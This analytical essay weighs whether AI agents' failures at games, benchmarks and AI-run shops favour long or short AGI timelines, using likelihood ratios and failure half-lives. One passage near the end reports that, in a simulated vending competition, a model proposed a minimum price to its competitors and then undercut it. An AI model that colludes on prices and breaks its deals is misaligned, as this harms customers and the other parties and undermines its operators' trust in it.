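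In an online debate about short timelines in 2025, one participant argued that people and language models make mistakes in different patterns. People get gradually worse at arithmetic as the numbers get longer, whereas models seemed to handle up to about eight digits and then fail abruptly. The participant had not tested this but leaned somewhat towards longer timelines because of it, and added that larger models might make more humanlike mistakes. The Tower of Hanoi results look similar, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from succeeding almost every time to failing almost every time with a few extra disks, but the Apple team tested no people for comparison.

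In July 2026 a researcher at METR (2026) re-examined a model's work on a project involving Slay the Spire and found moderate problems that had not been obvious when the researcher first scored it. The researcher's impression is that models' work often looks good at first and worse on closer examination, while a first look at a person's work is much more informative.

If a new bookkeeper gets a hundred invoices right, the owner of the business can reasonably stop checking. A model that gets a hundred right may still make a mistake on the next one that no bookkeeper would make, so somebody has to keep checking its work. People could therefore keep jobs that AI can mostly do.

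But a mistake that seems strange to us isn't necessarily hard to fix. People with short timelines also expected an inhuman pattern of errors, as the description of Agent-1 in *AI 2027* shows. The pattern favours long timelines only if the strange mistakes have a cause that more training won't fix.

### Separate faults, or one that training can fix

Some failures have separate causes. Models miscount letters because software splits text into tokens, and Claudius gave discounts probably because Anthropic had trained it to be helpful. Fixing one would not help with the other. Even if the more serious failures share a cause, more training, better tools and better notes may fix it.

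The recent history of coding agents supports the second possibility. Two months after calling agents slop, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and compared the new agents to a powerful alien tool. Wiblin attributes the change mainly to Claude Opus 4.5. That December, programmers reported that it had built entire games and apps from one short prompt, working alone for 10 or 20 hours. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. Developers had used more data and computing power, and errors at each step had become rare enough for long tasks to succeed.

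Karpathy changed his mind about programming, which is narrower than AGI. Ruthenis could likewise say that coding has become one of the fixed tasks he expected models to do reliably. But he had also written that software agents break down once a program gets complex enough, and he expected the evidence to have nearly ruled out rival theories by the end of 2025. Programmers instead began to trust the agents around then. He did allow one exception, that his other predictions might fail if AI solved mathematics. Refuting a single geometry conjecture falls well short of that, but it makes the exception harder to ignore.

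In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes AI companies' bet that practice on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of simulated settings, will produce a general ability to solve problems. A model with that ability would not need to change its weights after release. An employee may take six months to become useful, but if six months of experience fitted into a context window, the model could learn the job by reading. Patel accepts that models in training learn about a millionth as much from each example as people do. Defenders of the bet reply that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses.

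In August 2025, according to Transformer, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

Patel is less optimistic about the bet, because a task can be easy to check and still hard to practise. Anyone can see whether an online order went through, yet models have improved at using websites much more slowly than at coding. A developer can make a thousand copies of a software project and set an agent to work on each, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising the same purchase, so AI companies build imitations of popular websites, which takes a lot of labour. If this is the main obstacle, models will be slow to learn any job that is hard to copy, and an AI that learned from its real work would have a great advantage.

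Perhaps agents lose track of what they are doing in long tasks because they have never practised them. Most of their training tasks are much shorter than a game of Pokémon, so a model may never have had to adapt over several days. Students who have written only three-paragraph essays also struggle with their first long paper. But people need only a few attempts at a long project to become fairly good at it, and some manage on the first. If a model needed thousands of examples for every length and type of project, it would still have a general weakness, even if lack of practice was the immediate cause of each failure.

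### Would a shared cause delay AGI?

A general weakness would not necessarily put AGI decades away. Ruthenis himself expects someone to find a different approach to AI that overcomes it, and in 2025 he roughly guessed that this would take 5 to 15 years, which means between 2030 and 2040. The early end of that range matches Kokotajlo's median for AGI.

Some forecasters agree that current models have little fluid intelligence but still expect human-level AI soon. One of them expects AI to automate AI research fully within five and a half years, and to surpass people at everything, including fluid intelligence, between three months and four years after that. This resembles the route through AI research that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect. Much of AI research consists of listing the obvious things to try and trying them, so knowledge and practised skill might be enough to automate it. Vast numbers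 of automated researchers could then look for whatever AI still lacked.

Critics find this circular, because AI research may require the same ability that the automated researchers are supposed to discover. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*, Jang, a robotics researcher, describes rebuilding the Go-playing program AlphaGo with AI tools. The models were good at running experiments and tuning settings, but struggled to choose the next question and get out of dead ends. Owen's early answer in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) is also no.

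An AI agent that can't abandon a failing line of research resembles Claude stuck in a cave in Pokémon. If both failures have the same cause, the Pokémon runs were more relevant to short timelines than they seemed, because the weakness they exposed would also slow the research meant to remove it. But the failures may have different causes, since Claude was held back partly by poor vision, which wouldn't hinder an agent reading experimental results.

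### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about what happens after a famous failure disappears.

| | One fault that current methods can't fix | One fault that training gradually fixes | Many separate faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous failures | Disappear one by one as developers work on them | Become rarer together | Disappear one by one as developers work on them |
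| Unfamiliar tasks | Newer models fail about as badly as older ones | Newer models do better at most of them | Results depend on the task |
| Improvement with practice | Stays poor | Grows from one model to the next | Grows only where its particular cause is fixed |

Claude's eventual victory in *Pokémon Red* is consistent with all three explanations in the table. An unfamiliar task distinguishes between them better, especially if the model can attempt it repeatedly, because researchers can then see whether it learns.

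### Learning an obscure board game

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) describes a benchmark designed for this purpose. EBR-bench has models play Earthborne Rangers, a game in which the player explores a wilderness using a deck of cards. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised how to win it. It also involves almost no spatial reasoning, so poor vision can't explain a bad result. An experienced player takes two to four hours to play the part used in the test, and may need dozens of games to master it.

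Each model received the rulebook, a database of the cards and a map, and played the same part of the game 10 or 30 times. It could take notes, and only the last fifth of the games counted towards its score, so it could experiment in the others. One experienced player achieved 20 of the 21 possible objectives in a game. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far lower, and they did no better after many games than at the start. They outscored the models of a year earlier only because they played better from the beginning.

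The models' worst mistakes involved fatigue, which is the game's version of injury. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, so a day lasted about 15 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points per round and lasted fewer than 8 rounds. Random play would take 3.5 and last just over 5. The models rushed towards objectives without first dealing with the animals and obstacles that were wearing them down, and they still did this after dozens of games.

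The models also experimented very little. Players build their deck before each game, and the best deck may be able to score twice as much as the worst. Even a crude classification gives 32 types of deck, yet every model used a single type for at least half of its practice games. When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, they achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with more specific instructions helped more. So the models had trouble discovering good strategies and some trouble applying them.

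Epoch AI concluded that models were still fairly limited by what was in their training data. In July this was good evidence for a shared weakness, because neither vision problems nor dishonest suppliers could explain the failures. Epoch AI also thought that focused training could plausibly improve the scores, and that AI companies had probably not bothered to do it.

According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's current page, leading models have scored above the median person on average since the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, and occasionally as high as the best person. Epoch AI recruited only 15 people for the comparison, and two dropped out. It found them through its designers' personal and professional networks and paid them $30 an hour to play through a text interface much like the one the models used. Their experience of the game varied.

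According to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's profile page for one of the researchers, Astra achieved a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. The card lets a player avoid much of the usual trouble with fatigue and travel. Earlier models had played it without seeing its potential, while the best human player had used it in the same way as Astra. Epoch AI has since banned the card, which makes sense if the aim is to test all-round play, and Astra's published score comes from games without it. But noticing that a card is overpowered is the sort of discovery that people say models can't make, although Astra may have worked it out from the card's text rather than from practice.

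A high score doesn't show that a model learned anything, since it might have played well from the start. Epoch AI therefore added a measure of learning:

learning gain = S₁₀ − S₂

S₁₀ is the better of a model's last two scores after eight practice games, and S₂ is the better of its two scores with no practice games. In July the gains were indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives in one version of the test, and other leading models gained 2 to 3. These gains are modest in a game with 21 objectives, but they fit the prediction in the middle column of the table and not the one in the left-hand column.

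An outside audit suggests that poor note-taking held models back on the benchmark. Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired, found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. The auditors wanted Epoch AI to make the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI refused because it considers keeping useful notes part of the ability it wants to measure, and it reports that more capable models now take better notes and learn more. False or unread notes also hurt performance in Pokémon and Vending-Bench. Poor use of experience is thus the best candidate for a cause that many of the failures share, and models have been getting better at using experience without any known change in how they store what they learn.

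### Unfamiliar games and unfamiliar jobs

One board game can't settle the matter, particularly as AI companies may have trained their newer models on similar games. But models have also improved at other games. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that leading models could barely beat the game some months earlier and now win more than 90% of attempts at the easiest setting, but at most 20% at the hardest. Astra's performance on the private games of ARC-AGI-3 is further evidence that Togelius's "almost certain failure" no longer describes the best models, at least when the harness preserves their reasoning. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize itself cautions that such closed environments don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

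Researchers have also begun to measure learning on tasks closer to work. Doubao (2026), the AI brand of the Chinese company ByteDance, has published a benchmark of 134 tasks in fields such as science, software and knowledge work. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours and receive feedback as they go. Experts averaged 57 hours on the tasks they timed. In experiments on long tasks of this kind, leading agents' learning speed has doubled about every three months among models released since September 2025. If that continues, the companies' bet looks good. However, someone designed the feedback for these tasks, whereas a shopkeeper may never find out why a customer didn't come back.

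AI does worse on real work that nobody has prepared for a machine. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet automate the organisation (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Newer models also fell short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

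Some weaknesses come back. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, a failing he had thought was in the past. This is easier to explain if models have several faults, and training against one can make another worse, than if they have a single fault that steadily fades.

Ruthenis's original theory, that models can solve only problems close to ones they have memorised, predicted progress in games and programming poorly. A weaker version could still be right, in which models learn well where feedback is quick and clear and badly where it is slow or absent. This would explain why they have improved so much at card games but still fall short of an ordinary employee, and it fits Wiblin's concern about messy work. It is compatible with either timeline, depending on how much slow and unclear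 feedback AI research involves.

### Ten failures can be one piece of evidence

When failures share a cause, the later ones add little to the case for long timelines, even though a long list can make that case look overwhelming. This applies to the ten games lost because a model can't make out doors. An example with assumed numbers shows how little the later failures add.

Suppose that current models may or may not have a general defect, and that the chance of this is 90% on the long-timeline view and 60% on the short one. A model with the defect fails each of ten tasks with a probability of 95%, and a model without it fails each with a probability of 30%. Once we know whether the model has the defect, the tasks are independent. The probability that it fails n tasks out of n is then

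on the long view: 0.9 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.3ⁿ

on the short view: 0.6 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.4 × 0.3ⁿ

The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second. The last column is the square of the ratio for one failure.

| Failures in a row | Correct ratio for the long view | Ratio if wrongly treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 1.47 | 2.11 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 12.0 |

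Starting from even odds, ten failures should raise the probability of long timelines to 60%, not 92%. Failures can only convince us that the defect exists, so however many we collect, the correct likelihood ratio can't exceed 90 to 60, the defect's probability if timelines are long against its probability if AGI is near. After three failures we are nearly certain the defect exists, and a fourth bankrupt shop adds almost nothing. The remaining question is whether a defect of this kind is really less likely if AGI is near. People who expect AGI soon and also think that current models lack fluid intelligence would put the defect's probability in that case closer to 90% than 60%, so for them even a hundred failures would be little evidence of long timelines.

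A list of successes has the same limitation. With these numbers, one success favours short timelines by 2.7 to 1. Ten successes favour them by only 4 to 1, whereas treating the ten as independent would give about 20,000 to 1. If one improvement in note-taking lets a model finish a cave, keep a shop open and learn a board game, forecasters should count the three successes as one piece of evidence.

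## Does it matter how long a failure lasts?

Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs wants AI to run every part of an organisation and says its failures give information about how far off full automation is. Observing those failures once gives little information about timelines, because people with short and long timelines alike expected clumsy agents in 2025. They disagree more about how long the failures will last. Someone who expects AGI within a few years has to expect most of today's weaknesses to disappear in that time, while someone who expects it in 2050 can accept that many will last longer.

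### The half-life of a failure

Suppose that every known failure has the same chance of disappearing each month, however old it is. The failures' *half-life* is the time it takes for half of them to disappear. Suppose this is 9 months if the short view is right and 36 months if the long view is right. Nobody has measured these half-lives, so they only illustrate the method.

The chance that a failure lasts at least t months is then 2^(−t/9) on the short view and 2^(−t/36) on the long one. Dividing the second by the first gives the likelihood ratio in favour of the long view:

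2^(−t/36) / 2^(−t/9) = 2^(t/9 − t/36) = 2^(t/12)

The longer a failure lasts, the more it favours the long view over the short one, by a ratio that doubles every year. After 12 months, 79% of failures remain under the long view and 40% under the short one, a ratio of 2 to 1. After 24 months, the shares are 63% and 16%, a ratio of 4 to 1.

A repair pulls the other way. In any given month, a failure that has lasted so far has about a 7.4% chance of going on the short view and 1.9% on the long one. Over a very short period the ratio of these chances is exactly 4 to 1, the same as the ratio of the half-lives. A repair therefore multiplies the odds by 4 in favour of the short view whenever it comes, but the wait has already multiplied them by 2^(t/12) in favour of the long view. The combined ratio for the long view is

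2^(t/12) / 4

This ratio is below 1 before month 24, 1 at month 24 and above 1 afterwards. A repair after 6 months favours the short view by 2.8 to 1, and a repair after 36 months favours the long view by 2 to 1. The later repair favours the long view because it cancels only part of the evidence from the three years of failure.

If h is the half-life on the short view and H the half-life on the long view, the break-even month is

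t* = log₂(H/h) / (1/h − 1/H)

| Half-life on short view | Half-life on long view | Break-even month | A repair after 15 months favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 36 months | 12 | long, 2.0 to 1 |
| 6 months | 36 months | 19 | short, 1.4 to 1 |
| 9 months | 36 months | 24 | short, 1.7 to 1 |
| 18 months | 36 months | 36 | short, 1.5 to 1 |
| 9 months | 18 months | 18 | short, 1.1 to 1 |
| 9 months | 72 months | 31 | short, 2.9 to 1 |

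Claude took about 15 months to finish *Pokémon Red*. In most rows, that is mild evidence for short timelines, but it counts against the prediction that failures will disappear within a few months.

The most doubtful assumption is that the chance of repair stays constant. On the route that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect, repairs might come slowly until AI automates AI research, and quickly after that. If failures had a half-life of 18 months until then under the short view, a failure that lasted two years would favour the long view by only 1.6 to 1, instead of 4 to 1. A forecaster who relies on this pattern should also accept that failures lasting well beyond the automation of research would be very strong evidence against the forecast.

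### How long the best-known failures lasted

The next table applies half-lives of 9 and 36 months to four failures, starting from the month each became widely known. Each failure has an easy standard and a strict one for whether it has been fixed.

| Failure | Standard of repair | Repaired? | Months | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon (February 2025) | Any model finishes, with any harness | Yes, May 2025 | 3 | short, 3.4 to 1 |
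| | Claude finishes *Red* with its simpler harness | Yes, May 2026 | 15 | short, 1.7 to 1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | A model matches the average person tested | Yes, December 2025 | 9 | short, 2.4 to 1 |
| | A competition entry scores 85% within strict computing limits | Not by December 2025 | 9 | long, 1.7 to 1 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | A model matches human efficiency with its developer's harness settings | Yes, September 2026 | 6 | short, 2.8 to 1 |
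| | A model does so with the Standard harness | Not by September 2026 | 6 | long, 1.4 to 1 |
| Running a shop (June 2025) | An office shop rarely loses money | Yes, December 2025 | 6 | short, 2.8 to 1 |
| | A full-sized shop makes a profit | Not by September 2026 | 15 | long, 2.4 to 1 |

The choice of standards affects the conclusion more than the arithmetic does. If the four failures were independent, together they would favour the short view by 64 to 1 under the easy standards and the long view by 3.4 to 1 under the strict ones. The failures probably share some causes, so neither total is right, but people can still draw opposite conclusions from the same events by choosing different standards.

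The dispute over ARC-AGI-2 is about how well people do. The leaderboard gives humans 100%, which only means that at least two people solved each task. The post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* calculates from the published data that, of the 9 or 10 people who tried each of the 120 tasks behind the leaderboard scores, about 4.8 solved it on average. The average person therefore scored 53% at most, and GPT-5.2 had reached that level by the end of 2025. But the testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved task, so they had a reason to skip hard ones, and more patient people might have scored higher. Even if the standard were 95%, a score OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra after 18 months, the repair would still favour the short view by 1.4 to 1.

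The strict standard comes from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, which requires a score of 85% on secret tasks within fixed computing limits. ARC Prize reports that the best of 1,455 teams in 2025 reached 24%, at a cost of 20 cents per task. The competition is a fair test of efficiency, but an AI could do nearly all human cognitive work and still be expensive, so the comparison with people is more relevant to forecasting AGI.

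The shop, Andon Market, is harder to judge because running it is a much bigger job than running the lunchroom fridge. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months the shop had taken about $20,000 and its budget had fallen from $100,000 to just over $60,000. Running the AI had cost about another $20,000. If the count for this harder job starts when the shop opened in April 2026, five months without a profit favours the long view by only 1.3 to 1.

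The table is also biased whichever standard is used. Every failure in it became known in February 2025 or later, so by late 2026 none had been known for 24 months. With these half-lives, every repair so far was bound to favour the short view, because there had not been time for a late one. ARC-AGI-1 is an older case that favours the long view. It came out in 2019, and no model matched the average person on it until OpenAI's o3 did in December 2024. A repair after about five years would favour the long view by 8 to 1. However, companies were spending far less on AI for most of that time, and a half-life of 9 months would be a strange assumption for 2019.

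The remedy is to list failures in advance and follow all of them. Someone who lists 20 current failures and checks them again after two years should find about 3 left if the short view is right and about 13 if the long view is right. Such a list would be much better evidence than a few famous cases, if its author also wrote down what would count as a repair.

### Is the failure really gone?

A failure can end because an engineer builds a harness around one obstacle or a company trains a model on one game. In April 2025 the developer of the Pokémon project told Engadget that Claude might beat the game after gaining only a tiny set of skills, and that the game would then stop being an interesting test. Wyeth gave a similar warning about what a victory would show.

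Suppose that narrow fixes like these arrive with a half-life of 18 months on either view, in addition to genuine repairs. If we can't tell which kind has occurred, the ratio of 4 to 1 for a repair becomes

(1/9 + 1/18) / (1/36 + 1/18) = 2

A modest suspicion about how the repair came about moves the break-even date from month 24 to month 12, which reverses the conclusion. Claude's 15-month repair now favours the long view by 1.2 to 1.

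Testing the model on an unfamiliar task that needs the same skill can reduce the suspicion. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, yet it scored only 7.8% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. Finishing a famous game was evidently a poor guide to how it would handle new ones in those conditions. The hidden games are useful for the same reason. According to ARC Prize, one prize-winning entrant found that scores on the public games did not reliably predict the entry's place on the leaderboard. The entry's best run had most of its elaborate harness switched off.

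A repair deserves most credit if the model succeeds repeatedly, including on unfamiliar versions of the task, with no more help than it had when it failed, and if later models keep the ability. Help that the model creates for itself is different from help that engineers supply, and the model should get credit for it, as an employee would for making a spreadsheet to track stock. Astra built its own tools for each game when ARC Prize let it write and run code. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another that predicted where the patrols would go.

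By these criteria, the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 is the most convincing. The best score on hidden games rose from 0.5% to 62.7% without a more helpful harness, though the failure is only partly fixed. The improvement in the office shop is the least convincing, since Anthropic changed its model, tools and procedures together. Pokémon falls between the two, because Fable 5 finished *FireRed* with less help than earlier models had, but it also knew the game well.

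### When new failures replace old ones

By the time a famous failure disappears, people have usually found others. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Andon Labs went from one vending machine to shops and cafés in about a year. New failures soon followed at the cafés. Willison (2026) quotes an account of a café in Stockholm where Mona, the agent in charge, ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, and the baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf labelled "Hall of Shame".

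A steady supply of new failures is compatible with either view. If the chance of repair is constant, a failure lasts on average for its half-life divided by ln 2, which is 13 months on the short view and 52 on the long one. If people discover one new failure every month, the number of unrepaired failures will settle at about 13 on the short view and 52 on the long one. Critics will always have examples to point to, even if each failure disappears quickly. A growing list of unrepaired failures would count against the short view more than a steady one, unless it grew only because more people were using AI for more things.

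The difficulty of the new tasks also matters. If models used to fail at jobs that take a person five minutes and now fail at jobs that take a week, the replacement of old failures by new ones is a sign of progress. If they still fail at five-minute jobs, the repairs have achieved less than they seem to. ARC Prize's tests have become harder in this sense with each version, and the organization is now considering tests of open-ended innovation.

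The shops fit this pattern less neatly. Claudius had no employees, so it could not have made Luna's mistake of forgetting its own attendance policy, which *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes. In simulation, the failures have moved from panic over a late delivery to something closer to business misconduct. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. These are failures at more advanced work. Mona also had a harder job than Claudius, but its mistake was elementary, because a café manager doesn't need advanced skills to know that eggs require a stove.

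A new failure may sometimes be an old one described differently. Claudius sold tungsten cubes below cost, while Luna, according to etailment, charged $48 for a history book that normally sells for $25. Anthropic had largely fixed the problem of selling at a loss by December 2025, but if the failure is defined as setting bad prices, it has lasted since June 2025. People who track failures over time should define them by the skill the AI lacks as well as by the incident. Otherwise, they will treat each new incident as the start of a new failure.

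### Famous failures attract effort

Some benchmarks have prize money attached to them, but ordinary weaknesses don't. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argues that once a benchmark offers a clear target and rewards, AI companies will optimise until they hit it. It adds that Poetiq's system beat the human average on ARC-AGI-2 without training on those specific tasks, so the effort does not always consist of practising for the test.

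Suppose that fame doubles the speed of repair on both views, reducing the half-lives to 4.5 and 18 months. The break-even date falls to month 12, and the Pokémon repair favours the long view by 1.4 to 1. We should therefore expect famous failures to disappear sooner whichever view is right, and we shouldn't use them to estimate how long ordinary weaknesses last. For the same reason, a famous failure that survives much effort is stronger evidence for long timelines. If it lasted 12 months, it would favour the long view by 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

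There is some evidence that less famous failures get fixed too. Epoch AI reported that models didn't improve with practice at the card game Earthborne Rangers, which had no large prizes and little publicity. About two months later, models passed the median person's score. But this is only one case, and companies may have trained for the game once Epoch AI drew attention to it.

### Failures that would change forecasters' minds

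The method works best when people predict which failures should be gone by what date. In an online discussion in early 2025, one forecaster, whose median for AGI was about seven years away, chose as a test software tasks that take a good engineer eight hours. The tasks would be realistic but require no prior knowledge of the project. The forecaster expected AI to succeed at 70% of them within 3 to 5 years if timelines were short, and would lengthen their own timelines if it did not.

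The forecaster also gave a rule for how far to move their median. If AI was still far from the target and the trend implied N years until it could do 64-hour tasks, the new median for AGI would be roughly 3N years away. Suppose that in 2029 AI could manage only two-hour tasks and that this length was doubling once a year. Reaching 64 hours would take five doublings, so N would be 5 and the new median would be about 15 years away. The forecaster gave only a 35% chance that AI would automate all AI research within five years, so they would have much less reason to change their mind if that didn't happen.

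In another exchange that year, two people with opposing views agreed on a test. The one with short timelines said they would lengthen their timelines significantly if METR's time horizons fell behind trend. The other, who expected no superhuman AI engineers before 2030, doubted that horizons would grow 16-fold in two years, and said that continued growth would make them very worried that AGI was near. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at one hour. By May 2026 METR had reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is at least 16-fold growth in about 15 months. By this test the sceptic should now expect AGI sooner.

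A third participant rejected the test because they could easily imagine the METR trend continuing while models' performance on real work lagged further behind. They would be impressed if a model could take an engineer's place, with the information on the engineer's computer, and reliably do a day's work. This is harder to check, but it covers the messy work that METR's tasks mostly leave out.

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* sets a higher standard than fixing failures. Its author thinks that AGI within three or four years would require at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, preferably including one that lets AI learn continuously. Wiblin saw no breakthrough of that kind behind the improvement in coding agents. By the author's standard, that favours the slow path, even though the agents became useful roughly when expected on the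 fast path. The author would not count slow adoption caused by regulation or entrenched interests as evidence against short timelines, unless these also slowed AI development itself.

According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna forecast a profit within three months, which Andon Labs' founders thought unlikely. But they thought better models could plausibly make the shop profitable during its three-year lease. If AI still can't run it well in spring 2029, the failure will have lasted 36 months, which favours the long view by 8 to 1 with the original half-lives. The founders would need a similar shop nearby with a human manager to tell bad management from a bad location.
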